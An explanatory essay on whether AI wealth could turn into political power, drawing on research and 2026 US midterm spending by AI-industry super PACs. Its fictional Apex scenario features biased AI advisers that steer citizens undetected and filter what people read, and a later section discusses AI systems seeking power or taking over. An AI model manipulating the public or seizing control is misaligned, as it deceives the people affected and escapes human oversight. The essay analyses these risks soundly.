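# AI Wealth, Political Power, and Whether Money Would Still Matter

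## What is the worry about AI wealth and political power?

Wealth has always bought some political influence, through campaign donations, lobbying, newspaper ownership and bribery. The worry is that AI could make fortunes so large and concentrated that this influence would become control. The full version of the worry depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do for pay, though definitions vary.

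Power today is unequal but still fairly spread out. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men in the world were together worth around $1 trillion when it was written. Yet the largest national economy earns only about a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart comes closest, with revenue of $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion GDP. Even that overstates Walmart's share, since GDP counts only the value a firm adds, while revenue includes what it paid its suppliers.

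### A chain of four steps

The argument that AI could upset this spread runs as follows.

1. AI systems do so much of the paid work that a large share of all income goes to AI and not to workers.
2. That income ends up in few hands.
3. Those hands convert it into laws, public offices and public opinion.
4. Nobody can afterwards reverse the result.

People who reject the conclusion get off at different steps, so it helps to take them apart.

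Laine (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour. An employer who once paid a person for mental work can instead pay for a data centre running software. This substitution would lower the labour share of national income (the part paid to workers) and raise the capital share (the part paid to owners). About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. Hadshar suggests that a similar fraction might go to AI labour once AI surpasses people at the vast majority of tasks, and that cognitive work alone might bring in tens of trillions.

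That indicates how much money is at stake, but it does not forecast anyone's revenue. Laine expects the price of skilled work to fall steeply, because anyone with enough computing hardware can run another copy of a capable AI system, and a seller competing with many copies cannot charge a human salary. Much of the saving might then go to buyers of the work, or to the owners of things that stay scarce, such as chips and electricity. Human pay could even rise for a while if the tasks that only people can do became the bottleneck.

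How concentrated the income from AI becomes depends on who owns the systems and how far ahead the best developer gets. Training a leading model already costs so much (an estimated $480 million for xAI's Grok-4) that few firms attempt it. Hadshar is more concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that one developer gets far ahead of the others. But this might never happen, or it might peter out and let other developers catch up. Strong commercial competition would also make good models widely available, and AI could then earn half of the world's income without giving anyone dominant political power.

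The easiest way to imagine AI wealth becoming power is through politics, because AI firms and their investors are already spending on the 2026 US elections. Hadshar imagines AI making such efforts more effective, for example by helping lobbyists target each member of Congress individually with offers of money and superhuman AI help for the next campaign. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a United States in which people keep the vote and elections go on much as before. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, relying on biased AI systems run by technology companies. Voters, who no longer have jobs, pick whoever promises the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment.

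AI wealth may also shift political power without anyone buying influence. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied the vast majority of government revenue, that reason would weaken, regardless of constitutional protections.

The claim of permanence depends partly on the loss of leverage, the ability to obtain concessions by withholding something the other side needs. People can withhold work by striking or obedience by rebelling, but Hadshar argues that these threats have little effect once machines do both the work and the fighting. Human dictators also die, whereas AI systems running a government could keep pursuing a dead ruler's aims indefinitely.

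This is the most speculative of the four steps. A commenter on Laine's essay objects that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists all thought their systems were unchangeable, and that technological change upset all of them. That history is a good reason for doubt, but those systems all depended on human workers and soldiers, and the argument for permanence is based on the premise that the next one would not.

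The steps also don't have to come in this order. A group that first seized a leading company or a government would find it easier to get rich, and Hadshar expects wealth, seizures of power and interference with public understanding to reinforce one another.

### The rival view: command instead of purchase

Some people accept that AI could concentrate power but think wealth is the wrong thing to watch. They argue that whoever controls the machines, the power grid and the weapons doesn't need to buy anything. Money is a transferable claim on other people's goods and services, and it has value only while others honour it. A group whose AI systems grow its food, build its data centres and protect its territory has little use for such claims and little reason to honour other people's.

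Part of Hadshar's own argument supports this view. She thinks a small group with a large AI workforce might seize a government without help from other people, in what writers on the subject call an AI-enabled coup. Another commenter on Laine's essay asks why an AI would transfer resources to someone just because they hold a government's currency.

Laine replies that money will continue unless a single AI system does all the economic planning. Even great abundance is finite, so something has to allocate it, and where many parties trade there will be prices, whether or not any human looks at them. This is a decent answer to the claim that money would vanish, but people who say money won't matter also mean other things. The argument leaves open who would hold the money and who would enforce their claim to it.

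The disagreement affects which safeguards would help. Taxes, competition law and limits on campaign spending all work against the danger of people buying political power. They would do little against people who could simply give orders to the systems that everyone else depends on. The useful safeguards in that case would be rules about who may give such orders and ways for outsiders to check them.

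### Money, capital, ownership and control

Writers on both sides tend to treat four ideas as interchangeable because they usually occur together. Laine separates some of them. Labour is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital goods are things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software. "Capital" means capital goods and the money that can pay for them, while "money" excludes the goods. He and Luke Drago kept these definitions in The Intelligence Curse, the longer series that grew out of the essay. The definitions are workable, but "capital" includes both a bank balance and a nuclear power plant, and the plant might remain useful even if the balance did not.

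In an ordinary data centre, an investment fund might own the building and the chips, while a cloud company leases and runs the site. The cloud company's engineers hold the passwords, decide which programs run and can lock anyone out. A utility supplies the electricity, and an AI developer pays a monthly fee for computing time.

The developer has money, which buys it computing time as long as the cloud company accepts payment. The fund has legal ownership, which entitles it to collect rent and take back the site when the lease ends. The cloud company has operational control, the practical ability to direct the machines, whoever owns them. The utility has leverage because it could stop all the chips by cutting the power, although it neither owns nor directs them. If the cloud company has handed the daily running of the site to an AI system, that system also has a good deal of operational control,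 although it owns nothing.

This usually makes no difference, because courts enforce contracts against everyone. But suppose the cloud company stops paying rent and refuses to leave. The fund sues and wins, and the court sends officers to change the locks. The value of the fund's ownership depends on whether those officers act. If the company also ran the software that the court, the police and the utility relied on, the fund might win its case and still not get the data centre back. People who expect wealth to still matter after AGI assume that the officers will enforce the judgment, while many of those who dismiss wealth assume that they will not, or that they will answer to somebody else.

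### Who would hold the wealth

The worry depends on who holds the wealth. The usual case is human owners and firms: the founders, shareholders and executives of AI companies, and perhaps of the chip and energy companies that supply them. They do not run the state, so the danger depends on how well they can use money to get the political outcomes they want.

States already make the law, and Hadshar thinks they will probably seek more control over AI as it becomes more capable, and might centralise its development in a single project. A government that drew its income from such a project would resemble a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people's work. Its citizens would have reason to fear that it no longer needed them, even if nobody had bought influence over it.

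AI systems could also gain power for themselves. Hadshar leaves this possibility outside the scope of her profile but acknowledges that they could seek power deliberately or end up with it without anyone having planned it. Either could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over society against human wishes, by force or gradually. She finds no clear line between power concentrated in humans and power concentrated in AI systems. For example, an owner may hold the title to everything but depend on vastly more intelligent AI advisers to carry out his wishes. One commenter on Laine's essay suspects that the advisers would really be in control.

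### Four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* provides terms for discussing how easily one kind of power turns into another. It defines power as "the capacity to get others to do things that they would otherwise not do" and traces it to four sources. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning and shared norms, and churches and political movements wield it. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory, which is the particular role of states.

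Each source has its own organisations and some independence from the others, and Mann thinks none can determine the structure of a whole society alone. G. William Domhoff, who studies the American power structure, stresses how readily the sources mix. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, he compares power to energy in the natural sciences because one kind of organisational power can turn into any other, for example economic power into political or religious into military.

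Domhoff's historical examples suggest that how much power wealth brings varies a great deal. In medieval Europe, states were weak, and merchants won an independence that they had in no other civilisation. In China, on his account, the state kept control of farm surpluses and trading networks. European merchants eventually lent rulers the money to raise armies, but the armies belonged to the rulers. Even a government's control of its army is imperfect. Soldiers usually form a body separate from the rest of the state, which is why military leaders can overthrow the politicians they serve.

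Mann's view of science gives a reason to doubt that AI companies will gain political power. He argues that science has greatly increased what people can do together but gives scientists very little power over others, because they serve those who already hold economic, political or military power. His example is nuclear power. If AGI followed that precedent, its inventors would end up working for a government. AGI may not follow it, though, because nuclear technology has only a few uses, while AGI would by definition be able to do almost anything that people do for pay. Its owner could use it as a lobbyist, propagandist, factory worker and guard, and so draw on all four of Mann's sources of power at once.

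### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar illustrates the worry with a fictional scenario. In 2029 a US firm called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. The system's successors improve rapidly, and within months competitors, some of them in China, begin making similar progress. Fearing China's industrial strength, the US government consolidates all American AI development in Project Fortress, under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex secures three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers.

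By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI. The combined firm would have 60% of the computing power used to train and run US AI systems. The council presents economic models that predict collapse and defeat by China if the merger is blocked. When citizens ask their personal AI advisers, which are mostly weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, the advisers tell them the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped.

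By 2035 the US economy has tripled in six years, growing about 20% a year, while other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox could seize the council outright and dictate terms to other nations. They don't need to, because their AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what everybody reads.

The story contains all four steps of the chain, but money does fairly little in the step where wealth becomes political power. Apex doesn't bribe anyone or fund any candidates. The government comes to depend on the AI companies for tax revenue, and Apex wins its seats through its early technical lead. From then on, the executives rule through their operational control of the council's machines, as the rival view would predict.

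The scenario also favours Apex. The bias in its systems goes undetected because weaker models cannot find traces of it. No agency insists on a second supplier, and no court or foreign government obstructs it. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, and reports that the experts she consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or interference with public understanding matter most. She thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning, but far from guaranteed.

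## What has AI industry money bought in politics so far?

The third of the argument's four steps, in which wealth becomes political power, is the easiest to check against recent events. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, which decided the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, people with fortunes in AI spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who would write the rules for their industry. Most of the candidates they backed won, but they lost most of the close races where they spent heavily, and their spending has not yet won them a federal law. However, close races may be a poor measure of what political money buys.

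### Two networks with opposite aims

Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. The override matters because states have led on AI regulation for the past three years, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, according to filings reviewed by Fortune and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

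Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First some months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency requirements for leading AI companies and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes overriding state laws (HR NEWS, 2026). Scripps News (2026) reported that the Public First network's nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. That condition has limited effect if Anthropic's money frees other donations for campaigning. Some critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business, according to the tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on the technology industry.

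Each network has one arm for each party, so that it can work with whoever controls Congress.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
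| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 (two races uncalled) | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and win counts come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried in the week of the election, and the Public First total is the group's own figure. The total from election filings is smaller. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that all AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. The gap is partly because White counts only spending for or against candidates for federal office, which excludes, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

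Neither total covers everything that AI fortunes paid for. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), puts Andreessen and Horowitz's giving across the whole election at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. Meta announced $65 million for its own two super PACs, which work on state contests. Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, spent more than $445 million, over five times as much as all the AI super PACs in White's tally, but his political aims were much broader than AI policy. The Straits Times' *US midterms*, another Bloomberg report, puts $205 million of his spending in Texas, where he supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, who lost.

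### A method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares a strategist and several donors. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive who lost her race for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) quotes Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, as saying that lawmakers in both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

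Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, and Leading the Future's rarely mentioned AI. The same donors paid for pro-Trump messages in one state and anti-Trump messages in another. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm praised House candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In New York, its Democratic arm attacked another candidate over his past work for a company that supplies President Trump's immigration enforcement. Fortune (2026) found that during the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups promised voters that their candidates would fight the Trump administration.

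This is sensible campaigning, but voters who elect a "MAGA warrior" have not endorsed a federal AI rulebook, and the winner has no reason to think they did.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. When he ran for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future made him its first target. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would in practice decide the winner.

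Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores. It mainly attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts from the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future.

Bores's allies spent far more. Public First reportedly spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, and Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, trailing 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted.

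Leading the Future could claim a victory, but it is hard to show that its money caused Bores's defeat. AI groups supporting Bores spent roughly twice as much as those opposing him, yet he lost. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million on him. Sledge reports that many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. But the margin was only four points, so $8 million of advertising against him might have decided the race.

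Even if the money did defeat him, Leading the Future did not gain an ally in Congress, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The RAISE Act remains law and takes effect in January 2027.

The campaign was meant to make an example of one legislator, but it mobilised the donors and activists who agreed with him. Leading the Future also lost some of its own support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to the Bloomberg report. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the group's named donors, said he would not give again.

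### Darline Graham's loss in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. Graham was a Republican senator whom Trump had picked for the race, in a state he had won by 18 points in 2024. The network helped her through a primary runoff, and a new allied committee, Building the Future, joined in during the final weeks, when the seat began to look unsafe. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the total at nearly $4.1 million, while TechCrunch's figure, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is $4.8 million for American Mission and Building the Future together.

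Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and ran on a technology programme that included more protection for children online. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, and Andrews will be South Carolina's first Democratic senator in more than two decades. Carson, who leads Public First with Stewart, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

He may be right, but the race does not prove it. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were also angry about rising prices and the war in Iran. Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas too, so Graham might well have lost without AI money, perhaps by more. Donors also sent much of the money because she was already in trouble, so spending and losing would go together even if the spending helped.

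Voters were hostile to AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports another exit poll result, in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That figure is probably too high as a measure of what moved votes, since a voter can call any number of things a major factor, and earlier polls had found that people did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. The local ballots on data centres are stronger evidence, because people were voting directly on data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 measures.

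### Why win rates say so little

About 85% of the congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, compared with 59% of those Public First supported. But a committee can get almost any win rate it likes by choosing whom to support.

The clearest case is Fairshake, whose spokesman told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost, including most of the industry's $64 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate. Crypto groups also spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, the kind of spending that adds wins to the record without changing who sits in Congress.

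The AI networks were even more cautious in November. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings. WIRED, cited by Stan, found that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The group's high win rate therefore mostly reflects its choice of candidates.

The same caution applies to Public First's record. It helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws. Bloomberg described the results as a run of wins for candidates who favour stricter oversight. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Rutinel unseated, but he won in a very good year for Democrats. The group's largest single investment was in Bores.

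Knowing which races were close helps avoid crediting the money for easy wins, but it doesn't show what the money did. That would require comparing an election with the same election without the advertising. Political scientists have done something similar with experiments on voters.

### What campaigning can and cannot do

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), collected 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign picks voters at random to receive letters, calls or visits, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters the campaign did not contact. The best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero, since most voters are following their party by November.

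There were exceptions. Early contact sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might care. More importantly for the AI networks, persuasion worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't just go by party label.

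These experiments mostly tested personal contact and mail, and only a few covered television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, compared neighbouring counties in different television markets and found that advertising won votes, with larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. So it is too strong to say that all campaign spending has zero effect, and AI systems might also persuade better than leaflets. Still, a small effect can change the winner only in a very close race.

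This helps to explain where Leading the Future put its money. According to TechCrunch, it spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought it could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Primaries also have fewer voters, and in a safe district the winner of the primary is nearly certain to take the seat. Crypto's results fit this pattern. White finds that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners, while Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. But Fairshake also spent $10 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton, who still won Illinois's Democratic Senate primary by nearly eight points.

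### Why is there so little money in politics?

The AI super PACs' $79 million is small compared with both the total raised in this election and what the industry has at stake. Candidates and committees raised more than $16 billion before election day, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), so $79 million is about half of one per cent of the total. AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure whose value depends partly on future law. If political spending could reliably buy the laws they want, they would probably have spent much more.

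In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined what money buys in American politics in general. Corporate contributions are tiny compared with what government decisions are worth to particular firms. They argue that this is because most political money comes from individuals, who give because they enjoy taking part or care about a cause, not as an investment. The paper also reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions relate to votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite effect to the one expected. Legislators' own beliefs, their party and their voters explained far more of how they voted.

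This is a serious problem for the view that laws are for sale. But floor votes in Congress are only the last stage of making a law, and much of what a donor might want happens earlier, when members decide which bills get a hearing and what the clauses say. Kalla and Broockman tested one part of that earlier stage, access to officials, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of the group's members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the visitors were donors.

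The experiment measured who got a meeting, not what happened afterwards. It does show that ordinary donors get access that other constituents don't, and an organisation that has just spent $600,000 on a member's election can presumably expect at least as much.

Lobbying may pay even better. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly, but the policies were worth so much to the firms that their average return on lobbying was still over 130%. An AI company facing a rule that would cost it billions could likewise find it worthwhile to pay for even a slight chance of changing the rule.

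### Blocking, and the threat of spending

Stopping a law in the United States is easier than passing one. A bill needs both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more resources did not win much more often than the other, while defenders of the existing rules usually won. This may explain the gifts to candidates in safe seats. Sledge suggests that Leading the Future may just want "a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass it.

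However, Leading the Future also needs Congress to pass a statute that overrides state AI laws. Deadlock protects the industry from new federal rules, but it leaves those state laws in force and lets states such as California and New York add more. Public First would need the same 60 votes to get stricter national oversight.

Threatening politicians could be the cheapest way to influence them. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), by Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, models an interest group that can threaten to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives way, the group keeps its money. Small contributions might therefore accompany a great deal of influence, which is one possible answer to the puzzle that Ansolabehere and his co-authors posed. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future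 had set out to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation altogether.

Deterrence is also very hard to observe, because nobody records the bills that members decided not to introduce. But a threat needs a credible track record, and the 2026 results damaged it. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear, and that they have less to fear now that Brown has beaten it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive group that would like this to be true, but the exit polls give members good reason to fear voters more.

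### Whose preferences become law?

Another way to look for the influence of wealth is to see whose preferred policies the government adopts. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. They compared the views of people with average incomes, affluent people (those near the top tenth of incomes) and organised interest groups. When four in five affluent people favoured a change, the government adopted it about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when only one in five did. After accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

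Critics have found good reasons to be careful about treating this as proof that America is an oligarchy, as many people have. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the rest, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the original study's statistical model explained little of the variation in outcomes and was prone to miss real influence by average citizens.

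Gilens and Page could still answer that if the middle class usually wins only because the affluent happen to agree with it, it is in a weak position whenever they disagree. AI regulation could become such an issue, since most of the public wants more of it and some of the richest people in the industry want less. But the study is limited evidence about billionaires, because a household at the 90th percentile is far less wealthy than the people who fund super PACs. Rich donors were also on both sides of the AI fight in 2026.

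### What policy has the spending secured?

Neither network has obtained the federal law it wants. The attempt to override state laws began before Leading the Future existed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump has since urged Congress to try again, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That order is the closest the industry has come to success, and it had more to do with Trump than with any candidate Leading the Future helped. Bloomberg reports that technology billionaires have spent vast sums courting Trump's favour. That may have been a better investment than backing candidates, though nobody has shown that it led to the order.

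Politicians helped by AI industry money have not always agreed with their backers afterwards. Leading the Future's $2 million helped the Republican Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, sounds closer to the group's position and stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Public First has allies in relevant positions, such as Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. But she already held that post when Public First helped her through a difficult primary, so the money protected an existing ally.

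The crypto industry's political spending has had more time to produce results. In 2025, after Fairshake's successful first election, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for digital tokens tied to the dollar. IBTimes UK reports that the industry's larger aim, the CLARITY Act, stalled in September 2026 for lack of 60 Senate votes, partly because of concern about Trump's own crypto businesses. Democrats will now control both chambers, and Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's most persistent critics, is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Ruben Gallego, whom the industry helped with about $10 million in 2024, has accused Fairshake of hypocrisy for spending heavily against Brown while leaving alone a Republican who had voted against its bill.

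The winning candidates backed by the AI networks do not take their seats until January 2027, so it is too early to judge what they will do in office. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028.

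## Why might wealth count for more politically when machines replace workers?

AI money bought rather little influence in the 2026 elections, partly because it depended on people's cooperation. Voters often rejected the side it backed, several winners ignored their donors, and Leading the Future lost a $25 million gift because OpenAI's own staff objected. According to the leverage argument, automation would remove many of these obstacles. Money would buy more because it could pay directly for machine work, and people without money would have less bargaining power because nobody would need their labour.

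### Turning money into work

Laine's 2024 essay starts from the observation that first-rate work is surprisingly hard to buy. His main example is rocketry. Jeff Bezos, who had about $4.7 billion at the time, founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. When Laine wrote, Blue Origin had almost as many employees as SpaceX (11,000 against 13,000), but SpaceX was far ahead. Laine doubts that more spending would have let Bezos overtake a rival with such unusual people and such an intense culture.

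The example of SpaceX and Blue Origin is weaker than it looks. A commenter replied that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, since it could also draw on investors, development contracts and its own income. Laine and Drago left the rocket companies out of The Intelligence Curse in 2025. But their general point doesn't depend on this example. Investors pay very high prices for stakes in the companies of a few talented founders, and they probably wouldn't if they could hire equally good people at ordinary salaries.

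Laine and Drago think hiring is hard because talent is rare, outsiders to a field can't easily recognise it, and the best people often care about something besides pay. A mathematician who loves elegant proofs may turn down a dull job at any salary. AI would ease all three problems, because an excellent system can be copied and the copies will do dull work as readily as interesting work.

Earlier machines didn't have this effect, because they needed people to operate them. In his first essay on the subject, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares office laptops with a future AI agent. A company that bought laptops in the 2010s still had to employ analysts to use them, and the analysts became more productive. Drago imagines an agent in 2030 that does an analyst's job 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. The company would buy the agent and stop hiring analysts.

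The leverage argument depends on AI replacing nearly everyone. If people remained necessary for even a few essential tasks, those people could have a lot of leverage. In January 2019, a handful of absent air traffic controllers halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and the same day President Trump agreed to end a 35-day government shutdown.

Another of Laine's commenters objected that rich companies often lose to upstarts even when they have the talent. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had its own chips, vast amounts of data and more cash than its rivals, but it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at the time of the comment. If big companies fail because they are badly organised or are protecting an existing business, they may still fail with a million copied researchers.

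Laine's reasoning suggests that the larger budget should win more often when machines replace workers. Upstarts usually win with people whom the incumbent failed to hire or keep, and they lose that advantage if everyone can rent the same AI workers. But today's rich may not stay on top, because AI could move money into different hands even as it makes money more powerful. English landowners before the Industrial Revolution had most of the wealth and the best political connections, yet they missed out on most of the new industrial fortunes.

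A donor could rent machines that do the work of thousands of pollsters, lawyers and organisers. Rival donors could do the same, so much of the extra effort might cancel out, as it may have done in the fight over Alex Bores. Movements that have little money and rely on volunteers are more likely to lose influence, because an evening of unpaid work would add almost nothing to what the machines were already doing.

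### What workers can withhold

Workers can strike, quit or refuse a particular task, which means they can influence decisions they have no formal authority over. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

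Most workers are easier to replace than AI researchers, so they have to act together to have the same effect. A strike works because production stops and the employer loses more than it would by settling. If AI systems can keep the business running, the strikers lose their wages and the employer loses very little, so workers could keep the legal right to strike but have it give them no bargaining power.

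A basic income, meaning a regular payment from the state to everyone, could replace lost wages, but it would not restore the leverage people had when they could threaten to stop working.

AI systems might refuse some orders too. Laine and Drago say AI workers can be bought "at least within the bounds of their training", and developers already train their models to turn down some requests. But the developer chooses those limits, whereas a human employee can object to things the employer never thought to forbid.

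Laine and Drago also expect AI to narrow nearly all the routes to power for people who start without wealth, such as founding companies, making discoveries or spreading ideas. Politics may be the least affected, because voters will probably want human politicians and because politicians write the rules. Cheap AI could even help poorer candidates by lowering the cost of campaigning, unless expensive systems are much better.

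### Why states invest in their people

Laine gives three reasons why states treat ordinary people better than they did a few centuries ago. The Enlightenment changed moral ideas, economic growth made generosity affordable, and states competing with one another gained from having educated, prosperous and fairly free citizens. AI would make generosity even more affordable, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. But states would no longer have a material interest in their citizens being productive.

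The Intelligence Curse applies this to teaching, a job many people expect to survive automation. Parents may well still want human teachers, but governments would have less reason to fund schools because educating a child would no longer produce a future taxpayer. Parents without wages couldn't pay the teachers themselves.

A formula shows how much tax revenue is at risk. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, take it from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP, is

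(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the capital share of income and ε reflects how much the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. Suppose that ε is 0.5, a value picked here only for illustration. A capital share of 40% then gives a ceiling of 46% of GDP, and a capital share of 90% gives less than 10%.

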